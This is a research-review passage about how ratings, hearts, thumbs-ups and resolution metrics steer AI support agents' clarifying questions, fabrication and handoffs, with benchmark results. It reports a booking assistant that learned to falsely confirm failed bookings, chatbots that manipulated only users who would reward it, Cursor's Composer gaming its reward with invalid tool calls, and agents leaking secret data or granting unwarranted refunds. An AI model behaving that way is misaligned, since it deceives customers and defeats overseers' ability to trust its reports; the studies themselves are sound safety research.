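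Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from making a bad behaviour more common. In the simple 57-to-43 example, this means deducting 0.28 points from every plain claim made without the answer, which exactly cancels the raters' bias. Those claims are hard to identify. Their version needs a detector that recognises agreement with a false statement, and a support agent would need one that recognises when its documents contain no answer. The researchers have not yet tested the correction in training.

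### Labelling a question by the answer it leads to

A rater normally sees the conversation so far and a few candidates for the next reply, which makes clarifying questions hard to judge in a way that hedged answers are not. Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return their boots, and one candidate says "30 days" while the other asks which pair they mean. The first looks finished, but to judge the second, the rater has to imagine the customer's reply and the agent's next answer.

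Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models so often presume one meaning of an ambiguous request. They call it speculation, and the mixed results on questions in HH-RLHF and LMArena do not settle it. Their remedy is to let the conversation run for another turn before anyone assigns a label:

1. Several people ask the same question, and each has a particular answer in mind.
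2. The model produces some direct answers and some clarifying questions.
3. Each person replies to the clarifying questions, and the model then gives each of them an answer.
4. Each candidate's score is the share of people who end up with the answer they expected.
5. If a direct answer and a question tie, the direct answer wins.

Suppose three customers ask how long they have to return a pair of boots. Two paid full price and have 30 days. The third bought in a sale and has 14. The direct answer "30 days" is right for two of the three. If the agent asks which pair each customer means and then answers correctly, it is right for all three, so the label favours the question. If all three had paid full price, both responses would be right for everyone and the tie rule would favour answering directly, which discourages pointless questions.

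But the rule also applies when both candidates score zero. If the agent cannot give any customer the right answer even after asking, the label favours an immediate wrong answer over the question. Admitting ignorance or handing off the conversation would be the right choice in that case, but the scheme has no label for either. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining is sometimes better than a wrong answer and leave abstention to future work.

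They tested the method on short factual questions, using language models to play the users. The test set had 1,960 questions, and human annotators had found more than one possible answer for 1,172 of them. The scores below are F1, which accounts for both missing and wrong answers and is 100 at best:

| Model's training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
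| Always asks, trained only on examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, with labels from an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, with labels from the later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained only on examples | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses whether to ask, with labels from the later answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Labels based on later answers beat those from the ordinary reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The reward model had trained on more than 3.8 million single-turn comparisons, yet Llama 3 did slightly worse when trained with its labels than when trained on examples alone. So judging one turn at a time is a poor way to identify useful questions. But this part of the experiment compared questions only with each other, so it does not show that raters prefer direct answers over good questions.

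The models were much less successful at deciding when to ask. The Llama 2 version answered directly 44% of the time, and its choices matched human judgments of which questions were ambiguous in 53.7% of cases. Random choices with the same share of direct answers would have matched in 52.1%. It did better on another measure, correctly choosing to answer directly 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for random choice. Always asking gives the best answers in the table, but it adds a turn for every customer, including those whose question was clear.

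The simulated users also make asking look more useful than it would be with real customers. They do not lose patience and close the chat, and the model that played them was given the correct answer before it replied. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it, which a real customer who does not know the refund period cannot do. Such hints may partly explain why asking helped even on unambiguous questions, where it raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3.

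A company with records of past chats could use the same idea without simulated users, by labelling each clarifying question according to whether the customer ended up with a correct answer. It would have to check that answer against its policies rather than rely on customers' ratings, because a question can raise satisfaction even when the answer that follows is wrong.

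## What happened when models were trained on live user signals

Besides preference labels, some companies have trained models on their users' actions, such as tapping a heart, giving a thumbs-up or keeping a piece of code. These cases are the best available test of premise 3, that the metric steers the agent's behaviour. Most involve chatbots and coding tools, because companies have published very little about training support agents this way.

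### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta ran the most careful public experiment, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave to the "love" reaction, a heart that Meta AI users can attach to a reply. Because users do this for only about one message in a thousand, Meta trained a reward model to predict how likely any reply was to get a heart. The training data was a million conversations, 10% of them with hearts.

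In the main training, the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. All three versions gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then tested the versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
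|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The training was otherwise identical, so this is good evidence that a user signal changes a model's behaviour, and that giving the signal more weight changes it more. Meta's researchers noticed the goodbyes while reading replies, then counted them. People tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant chat, and in the training data a message with "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the heaviest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, most often when the user's message was unclear and a clarifying question would have been the natural reply.

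The extra goodbyes explain little of the gain in hearts. At twice the average rate of hearts per reply, they would bring in about 21 more hearts per million replies, out of an increase of 280. Much of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone. A general shift in tone is harder to measure than a repeated "bye", and a rise in plausible false answers would be harder still.

Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a question about half as often. But Han and colleagues counted offers such as "How can I help you further?", so the drop is weak evidence about clarifying questions.

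Users gave hearts to factual answers that they perceived as correct, and the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. The researchers concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone and style. Their published results for the three versions don't include factual accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether training on hearts produced more false answers.

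### Thumbs-up for answers, none for questions

Clarifying questions come up in Meta's work on AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters. The model's main reward came from annotators who judged which replies were more engaging. Meta also trained smaller models to predict users' behaviour, including whether they would give a thumbs-up or write again within ten minutes.

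Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early reply that asked for clarification, but reacted to the later concrete answer. The model that predicted thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions.

This happens because a thumbs-up counts only for the message it is attached to. In the example of the customer with two pairs of boots, suppose that 10% of customers give a thumbs-up to a right answer, 2% to a wrong one and none to a question. An agent that guesses which pair the customer means is right half the time, so 6% of customers give it a thumbs-up. If it asks first, 80% reply and 97% of those get the right answer, so about 7.8% of all customers give a thumbs-up. Asking earns more thumbs-ups over the whole conversation, but a model that scores single messages gives the question 0% and the guess 6%.

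Nie and colleagues found other problems with the signal. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. The balance of positive and negative reactions also varied so much between types of chat, such as romantic role-play and image requests, that a model could predict reactions from the type of chat without judging the reply.

The failed release of version 12 gave Meta another reason for caution. Training had optimised the model too heavily for a reward model's scores. On prompts from real users, the reward model preferred the new version to the old one 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On internal prompts the figure was only 43.7%, and after the release, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Meta stopped optimising the user signals directly and now uses them as additional scores when it ranks candidate replies, the best of which become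 training examples. This limits how far training can optimise for a thumbs-up, although the bias against questions can still affect the ranking.

The characters are an entertainment product, and most of their conversations involve nothing like a refund rule that a reply could get wrong. Nie and colleagues also describe a bias in the scores but do not count how many clarifying questions users lost because of it. Their evidence shows how customer reactions could penalise questions, but not how large the effect would be in a support agent.

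### The GPT-4o update

Meta discovered its mistake because users became less engaged. OpenAI had no such warning before it released its flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first post about the episode, OpenAI described the resulting replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

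The company presented this explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data, and neither post compares versions with and without the ratings. The episode is therefore weaker causal evidence than Meta's experiment with hearts.

It is better evidence of how a company can miss the problem. The offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' positive reactions. The fault became clear within two days of the full release, and the rollback took around 24 hours.

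At the time, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases. The company has since promised to treat such problems as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B results look good. A support team that compares agents by resolution rate needs a similar rule.

### Simulated customers, failed bookings and refunds

The closest experiment to fabrication in customer service used simulated users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) includes a booking assistant for tasks such as reserving a flight. The booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Reinforcement learning on user feedback led the assistant to claim that bookings had succeeded, because this could earn a good rating before the user found out. Sometimes it tried to steer the user away from booking.

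This report classes the false confirmation as a lie rather than a fabrication, because the assistant had the tool's error message. But the incentive is the same, since an honest report of failure disappoints the customer before they give a rating, while a false confirmation disappoints them only afterwards. The researchers chose situations where they expected harmful behaviour, so the result shows that this kind of training can produce false confirmations, but not how common they would be.

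The trained chatbots in the paper also learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in users who would reward it, and still gave appropriate advice to others. If a support agent learned something similar, an auditor posing as a sceptical customer might see only honest answers.

A model can also adapt to a score without any change to its weights. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave a simulated service agent a memory of its past actions and the ratings they had received. Each round went as follows:

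1. A language model playing the customer wrote a request, such as a complaint about a torn book or a question about the returns policy.
2. The service agent saw the request, examples of past successes and failures, and the success rate of each kind of action. It then chose an action, such as explaining a policy, arranging an exchange or issuing a refund.
3. Another model, acting as the customer, rated the response.
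4. The rating went into the agent's memory for the next round.

The run lasted 100 rounds, and every ten rounds the researchers tested the agent on ten requests. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when the share of unsafe responses rose suddenly. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. After that, it associated refunds with high ratings and began to favour refunds regardless of the request.

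One run with ten test requests is a small sample, and the evaluator's instructions matter a great deal. The appendix includes a version for a sales test that scores a lie about the product at 0.9 to 1.0 and an honest admission that the product lacks a feature at 0.2 or less. An agent that learned to lie under that evaluator would be doing what the score rewards.

Shao and colleagues also ran a more controlled test with 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance. They wrote the memories by hand, with three past successes and three failures in each, and gave them to seven leading models. On average, 71.8% of responses were unsafe, meaning that the model did what had succeeded before, against the interests of the user or the company, compared with none when the models had no memories. When the models were told to treat the memories as reference only and decide independently, the figure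 fell to 51.4%.

The comparison with no memory shows that the record caused the bad decisions. But the researchers wrote the records to show the bad action succeeding, so the percentages measure how readily models follow a misleading record, not how often real ratings would create one. The experiment suggests that a support agent whose prompt includes its own satisfaction figures may start trying to raise them, even if nobody trains it to.

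### Composer learned to ask too much

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found a model moving in the opposite direction. The model, Composer, edits users' code on request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the method raised the measure of edits that stayed in the user's code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. But part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Cursor saw in its monitoring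 that the share of responses with edits was falling, and it changed the reward to stabilise that share. It has not published the old formula or the new one.

Composer also learned to avoid penalties by making invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The model uses tool calls to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so these failures weren't counted. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and scoring them as negative.

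A CSAT average that leaves out transferred conversations has the same gap. Composer's broken calls show that a model can find such a gap through training alone.

### Whichever action escapes the penalty

Composer asked questions too often, while containment rewards an agent for asking or handing off too little. In both cases, the model moves towards whichever action avoids the penalty. A missing reward can also act as a penalty. When training keeps only the best of four replies, a question that scores zero is discarded if any answer scores even slightly higher.

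Three simple scoring rules show how the direction can change. Cursor has not said what the quirk was, so the second rule is a guess at the kind of reward that could produce Composer's behaviour.

| Scoring rule | Right answer | Wrong answer | Asking or handing off | Answering scores better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward customers who leave without an operator | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | always |
| Penalise mistakes only | 0 | −1 | 0 | never |
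| Penalise mistakes, with a small charge for not answering | 0 | −1 | −0.1 | the chance of being right is above 90% |

(The zero in the first row is for handoffs only.)

Under the second rule, an answer with probability p of being right scores −(1 − p) on average, and asking scores 0. Asking is better unless the model is certain, when the two tie. Adding a small penalty for asking makes answering better once p passes a threshold. In the third row, this penalty is a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, the same ratio as a $6 handoff to a $60 error, so the threshold is also 90%.

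How far a model's behavior shifts in the direction the rule predicts depends on other parts of the training. With a weight of 0.3 on hearts, Meta's chatbot sometimes said "bye" turn after turn. With a weight of 0.1, it still said "bye" more often but did not repeat it in this way.

Fabrication is harder to notice than avoiding the task. Cursor could see Composer's editing rate fall on a chart, and a support manager would soon notice an agent that questioned or transferred every customer. If an agent starts fabricating more often, the only change on the same dashboard may be a better resolution rate. Cursor argues that real users trying to get work done are less forgiving than a simulated test, so each attempt to cheat becomes a kind of bug report. That works when users can run the code and see it fail, but a customer who is given an invented refund rule usually can't test it until the refund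 is due.

### How few of these cases involve customer support

No one has publicly reported training a working support agent on customers' reactions and then counting its fabrications. Intercom's Apex comes closest because its training used real resolution outcomes, but Intercom has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of using those outcomes on how often Apex gives answers its source documents don't support.

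Other companies that describe their methods rely on different signals. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) rewards a support agent at T-Tech for claims that the evidence supports. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) use operators' acceptances and corrections of a system's suggestions to train it to defer. Gupta and Tang (2026) explain in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* that staff at the bank Nubank improve support agents by revising prompts and scoring the results with language models. Nubank also measures customer satisfaction, so ratings could still influence which prompts it keeps.

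The most detailed account comes from Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) set out to replace GPT-5.4 with their own smaller model for handling complaints about missing items, late deliveries and refunds. They used an outside model to look for failed conversations, with independent reviews of the evidence, because they considered low satisfaction too weak to prove that a conversation had gone wrong. They then trained their model on corrected versions of its own mistakes. They did not use reinforcement learning on outcomes because they had no reward that tracked user satisfaction.

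Satisfaction ratings and confirmed errors did not always improve together. After the first update, the share of simulated conversations with a confirmed error fell from 6.42% to 4.35%, but the model's satisfaction score in live use fell from 4.6 to 8.0 points below GPT-5.4's. A company that watched only ratings might have abandoned the update. The early ratings were few, and the live and simulated conversations were different, so this mismatch may be partly noise. After five updates, the error rate was 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, and satisfaction was 1.7 points higher than GPT-5.4's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Keeta had therefore brought satisfaction level with GPT-5.4's without training on satisfaction.

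Jiang and colleagues also produced a support agent that transferred customers to a person too readily. They used a common form of preference training on the same few hundred corrections, teaching the model to prefer each correction to the original mistake. The model began transferring customers in the first turn and passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases, compared with 94.1% for the method Keeta adopted. The researchers blame the small amount of fixed training text, so the problem didn't come from optimizing a live metric. But the model's error rate was 1.88%, slightly better than the adopted model's, because an agent that transfers everyone has few chances to make a mistake. A company that selected on errors alone would have chosen it. Measuring containment would have exposed the problem immediately, which is a good reason to keep tracking it alongside accuracy.

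## Do agents ask when they should? Tests of clarifying questions

Counting errors and transfers doesn't show whether an agent should have asked a question, because chat records rarely include what the customer had in mind. Researchers therefore take a complete task and remove a detail, so they know when a question is necessary. They can then identify both agents that guess and agents that ask too much, as Cursor's Composer does.

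### Making a task incomplete

Suppose a customer asks, "How long do I have to return the boots I bought in the sale?" The account shows two pairs. The shop allows 14 days for the sale pair and 30 for the full-price pair, so the right answer is 14. A tester deletes "I bought in the sale" and gives the agent the shorter question. Another language model plays the customer. The tester tells it which pair the customer means and instructs it to say so only if the agent asks.

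The agent might answer "30 days", which is wrong, or "14 days", which is right by luck. It might ask the customer to say more, and learn only that they want to return some boots. Or it might ask which pair they mean and then answer correctly. The tester also runs the complete version, where the agent doesn't need to ask about the pair.

Deleting a detail does not always make a question necessary. If the account showed only one pair of boots, the agent could work out the answer alone. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a collection of 285 incomplete tasks published in February 2026, check for this by experiment. A language model picks out the details in a task and scores each from 0 to 1 for how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it. The priority for removal is

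criticality × (1 − guessability)

Agents then attempt the shortened task several times. If they always fail, the deleted detail was critical, and if they always succeed, they did not need to ask for it. Mixed results mean success depends on what the agent assumes. Pu and colleagues discard a task if the deletion has turned it into a different but valid one, as when a request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users.

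In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that if a simulated customer reveals its goal no matter what it is asked, a model in training can earn rewards without learning to ask good questions. Their simulated customer gives details only when the question is specific and relevant.

### Why the ask rate misleads

Such a test can measure how often the agent asks when a detail is missing, how often it asks when nothing is missing, whether its questions recover the detail, and whether it gets the task right. The table gives these figures for three invented agents, each handling 100 requests with a detail missing and 100 complete ones. An agent always answers correctly if the customer has specified which boots they mean, and otherwise guesses right half the time.

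| Agent | Asks when the detail is missing | Asks when the request is complete | Recovers the missing detail | Right answers when the detail is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks everyone to say more | 100% | 100% | 20% | 60% |
| Asks which pair, when it notices there are two | 60% | 5% | 54% | 77% |
| Never asks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The agent with the highest ask rate bothers every customer with a question but gets only ten more answers right than the agent that never asks. The last column can also mislead, because it counts lucky guesses as correct answers.

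Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, scores the decision to ask separately from the result. Half the tasks in his shopping and household tests are incomplete, and he calculates

precision = incomplete tasks in which the agent asked ÷ all tasks in which it asked

recall = incomplete tasks in which the agent asked ÷ all incomplete tasks

The invented agent that asks "Which pair?" has 92% precision and 60% recall. The one that asks everyone a question has perfect recall but only 50% precision.

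### Results from February and May 2026

In one part of LHAW, agents use software tools on 100 incomplete tasks. Pu and colleagues ran each model three times per task, with and without a way to ask the user, and counted a task as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Attempts in which it asked | Solved, unable to ask | Solved, able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
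| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |

The same models solved 87% to 100% of the complete tasks, so asking recovered much but not all of the loss. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, although GPT-5.2 asked far more often. Each of its questions added 0.07 points, compared with 0.17 for each of Sonnet's. A judging model determined that GPT-5.2 over-clarified in 38% of the attempts in which it asked.

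Agents can also ask too rarely. On Pu and colleagues' code-repair tasks, Sonnet asked questions in 11% of attempts, and having the option to ask did not improve its solve rate. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and the option raised its solve rate from 69% to 91%.

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) introduced AskBench the same month in *When and What to Ask*. They tested older models on 400 exam-style questions in fields such as medicine and maths, with details removed or blurred. Gemini 2.5 Pro collected every missing detail only 12% of the time before answering, yet 57% of its answers were right. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 12% and 50%. Some of the details may not have affected the answer, and the models may have guessed others. A test that checked only final answers would not have shown how rarely the models collected all the missing details.

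Zhao and colleagues then trained a small model to ask clarifying questions. The model earned 1 point for a question that covered every missing detail and 0.8 for one that covered some. It lost 0.8 points for a question that covered none and 2 for answering too early. After training, it collected all the missing details 68% of the time, up from 21%, and its accuracy rose from 33% to 62%.

But it also began asking questions when requests were clear. On a separate set of tasks, it answered only 62.5% of the clear ones directly, down from 100% before training. The published percentages fit a sample of eight clear tasks, so the drop may reflect only three needless questions. The reward is still a likely cause, because every training request had something missing and the model had no examples of when to answer immediately.

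*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, May 2026) tested three models on tasks with incomplete instructions in a simulated company, with 100 sessions per model. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with 11% for Sonnet. The tasks were hard even with complete instructions, and a gap of eight sessions is weak evidence about which model asked better questions, but the results show that frequent asking does not guarantee success.

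Pu and colleagues had tested the same three models on tasks from the same simulated company and recorded ask rates of 87%, 79% and 32%. Gulati and colleagues call their results consistent with the earlier ones, but only the ranking of the models matches, not the rates. The two studies used different tasks and ran the agents differently, so the finding that Gemini 3 Flash never asks applies only to Gulati and colleagues' set-up.

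Gulati and colleagues also measured how quickly a missing detail loses its value. They stopped the agents from asking and supplied the detail themselves at a fixed point in the task. In tests with software tools, agents succeeded 40% of the time if they never learned a missing goal, 78% if they learned it a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths. Information about which data to use remained somewhat useful until about halfway through.

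In the paper's code-repair tests, agents that learned the goal nine tenths of the way through still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. These results contradict the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that a detail supplied after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no detail at all. The simpler lesson for a support agent is to ask which boots the customer means before issuing the refund.

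### Missing goals and missing rules

Of these tests, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) used the newest models. The researchers adapted 48 computer tasks and wrote six incomplete versions of each, in which the goal, the context or the rules were either vague or missing. They tested five models, including two versions each of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, with four harnesses (the software that gives a model its instructions and carries out its tool calls). They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

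A run succeeds only if the agent finishes the task and obeys every rule in the complete instructions. When agents were given those instructions, they finished the task in 77.0% of runs and succeeded in 76.5%.

| What is wrong with the instructions | Agent asked | Agent finished | Agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague goal | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| No goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Vague context | 11.7% | 30.4% | 27.8% |
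| No context | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Vague rules | 5.8% | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| No rules | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Agents asked for clarification least often when a rule was missing, probably because they could still finish the task. They finished slightly more often without the rules than with them, but every run they finished without the rules broke one. A company that counted finished tasks would therefore record better results when the rules were missing.

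Expecting an agent to ask about a rule that nobody has mentioned is partly unfair. But some of the tools gave access to protected material, which should have made a careful agent hesitate. Huang and colleagues examined 141 runs of one model and harness without the rules, and 134 exposed secret or internal data.

Agents also asked more often about a missing goal than a vague one. Pu and colleagues similarly observed that vague wording such as "the file" often led agents to make wrong assumptions with confidence, while a complete gap might make them notice that information was missing. A support agent could therefore guess wrong when a customer who owns two pairs of boots writes "my boots", because the message has no obvious gap.

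Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test. Huang and colleagues instead estimated what answers would have been worth by replacing the result of each run that asked with the average result for the complete task:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is the actual result, and F is the success rate of the same model and harness with complete instructions. Averaged over all runs, success without a goal rises from 12.5% to 36.6%. Without the rules, it rises only from 0% to 3.2%, because the agent asked a question in so few runs. The estimate assumes that the user would supply everything missing and that the agent would then do as well as if it had had complete instructions from the start.

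The harness mattered more than the model. Agents asked in 26.6% of runs on incomplete tasks with the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. The larger DeepSeek model asked in 47.3% of these runs with NullClaw and 3.0% with OpenClaw. Agents also asked more often on complete tasks with NullClaw, by about six percentage points. A company can therefore change how often its agent asks by changing the harness, without training the model. This supports premise 3, although none of these tests involved a business metric.

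### Tests set in customer service

Tau-bench simulates customers of a shop and an airline, and gives the agent tools for tasks such as changing orders and bookings. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) class it and its successor, τ²-bench, as tests that focus on whether the agent carries out the operation correctly. Under that kind of scoring, asking a question improves the agent's score only if the reply leads to the right result.

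In June 2026, Deng and colleagues made the customers' requests in tau-bench vague and added a separate model that reads the result of each tool call and asks the customer for any detail that seems to be missing. In their retail example, a call fails for lack of information, the model asks the customer for it, and the agent repeats the call correctly.

They trained this model by rewarding questions whose replies raised the probability it gave to the customer's true goal. For comparison, they trained another version with a language model that judged the quality of each question. The percentages average the shop and airline results:

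| Who asks the questions | Tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained model | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Model rewarded for questions that a judge rated highly | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Model rewarded for useful replies | 17.8% | 1.3 |

The model that asked least did best, and the one trained to score well with a judge did worse than asking no questions. But the differences are small, and there were only 50 airline tasks. Deng and colleagues' method also relies on the problem showing up in the tool's result. If the agent refunds the wrong pair of boots, the call succeeds, and the result may not show the mistake.

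Ng and colleagues' own test, ServiceBench, came out in October 2026. They built its 2,500 scenarios from public complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery firms. The simulated customer knows the whole story but opens with only part of it, and reveals more depending on how the agent responds. The conversation ends when the customer accepts a resolution or gives up.

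Most agents offered compensation before much of the story had come out. In 92% of conversations, Qwen3-32B made an offer in its first reply, when less than a fifth of the story had come out. DeepSeek V4 Pro usually waited until its second reply, but even then only 29% had. When the researchers gave agents the full story at the start, a judging model rated their handling as fairer.

An early offer can still look like success. In the retail scenarios, customers accepted a resolution from Qwen in 94% of conversations and from DeepSeek in 86%. But Qwen gave away 63% more compensation, and its handling scored 3.3 out of 5 for fairness, against DeepSeek's 3.7. A company that counted accepted resolutions would have picked Qwen. Ng and colleagues measure how much the agent has learned, which is not quite the same as how well it asks, since customers may volunteer details unasked.

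### CIGAsk: paying for useful questions

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, September 2026) introduces CIGAsk, a training method that separates the decision to ask from the quality of the question. The name comes from "counterfactual information gain", which is how much better a model can predict the right answer with the customer's reply than without it.

During training, the model attempts each request five times and may ask a simulated user up to three questions per attempt. The final answer earns a score between 0 and 1 for how closely its words match the right answer. Each question also earns

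0.3 × ln(probability of the right answer with the reply ÷ probability without it)

A copy of the model that stays frozen during training supplies both probabilities. Suppose it gives "14 days" a probability of 0.4 before the customer says which boots they mean and 0.9 afterwards. The reward for the question is 0.3 × ln(0.9/0.4), or about 0.24. If the agent asks the customer to say more and learns nothing, the probability stays at 0.4 and the reward is zero. The method limits the logarithm to between −0.5 and 2, so the reward for one question can range from −0.15 to 0.6.

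This reward can't teach a model to ask if it never tries, so Li and colleagues add a bonus that depends on whether human annotators marked the request as ambiguous:

| Request | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The software compares the five attempts and makes the better ones more likely. The answer score and the bonus affect everything the model wrote in an attempt, but the reward for a question affects only that question. Labels based on future turns, by contrast, depend only on the answer a question leads to.

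The main test has 1,952 questions about tables in financial reports. The final column uses the complete method's rates to show why the mix of requests matters.

| Version of the model | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Needless share of its questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% | – |
| Prompt to ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% | – |
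| Prompt that leaves the choice to the model | 0.481 | 33% | 41% | – |
| Trained on examples only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% | – |
| Rewarded for the final answer only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% | – |
| With the question reward added | 0.736 | 17% | 4% | – |
| With the ambiguity bonus added | 0.744 | 76% | 17% | – |
| With both (CIGAsk) | 0.795 | 87% | 26% | 61% |

Prompting alone worked badly. One prompt made the model ask every user for clarification, and another made it do so more often for clear requests than for ambiguous ones. The questions could also be useless. When asked for an "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covered two years, the prompted model requested more context, got the same question back and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

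That finding comes from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a few prompts. Matsnev had more success in June 2026 with a prompt that makes the agent rate its confidence in its next action separately from its doubt about the request. If the doubt passes a set level, the software makes the agent ask. Across five larger models, this method raised a combined measure of precision and recall on the household tasks by 73% over a prompt that asked for a single confidence rating. This suggests that prompting can help agents at least decide whether to ask.

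The 61% in the table is a reason for caution about CIGAsk. About 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, the model would ask a clarifying question for about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so 61% of its questions would be needless. If half the requests were ambiguous, as in Matsnev's tests, only 23% of the same model's questions would be needless.

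The question reward may be part of the cause, since adding it to the bonus raised needless asking from 17% to 26%. A reply that makes the right answer 2.7 times as likely earns a reward of 0.3, which offsets the penalty for questioning a clear request.

Li and colleagues also tested a version in which the model in training, rather than the frozen copy, scored the model's questions. The answer score fell to 0.607, and the model asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests. The researchers ran each version once, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

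Like the labels based on future turns, the method also gives the model no option to admit ignorance or hand off.

### Would real customers wait?

Most of the simulated customers in these tests never lose patience, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training assumes a cooperative user and that they have not tested it with real people.

If a fifth of customers leave when asked a question, the invented agent that questions everyone answers 48% of incomplete requests correctly instead of 60%, which is worse than never asking. It also loses a fifth of the customers whose requests were complete. The agent that asks which pair falls from 77% to 66% and loses only 1% of the customers with complete requests. It answers more incomplete requests correctly than the agent that never asks as long as more than 53% of customers reply.

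Customer impatience is therefore a strong argument against vague or needless questions, but a weaker one against good questions. If customers left at the same rate, CIGAsk's 218 needless questions would drive away about 44 of every 1,000 customers whose requests were already clear.

The simulations can't show how many real customers leave after a clarifying question. Intercom's price list has a rule for customers who never reply to one, so this does happen, but the rule doesn't show how often. In ServiceBench, between 1% and 48% of simulated customers gave up, depending on the model and the industry, but they were reacting to the whole conversation, and a language model decided when they quit.

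One result from that test suggests that agents can learn more without losing customers. Ng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on good examples of complaint handling and on comparisons that targeted faults such as offering compensation too early. The share of customers who gave up fell from 21% to 4%, and average compensation fell by almost half. The training changed several behaviors at once, so better questions may explain only part of the improvement.

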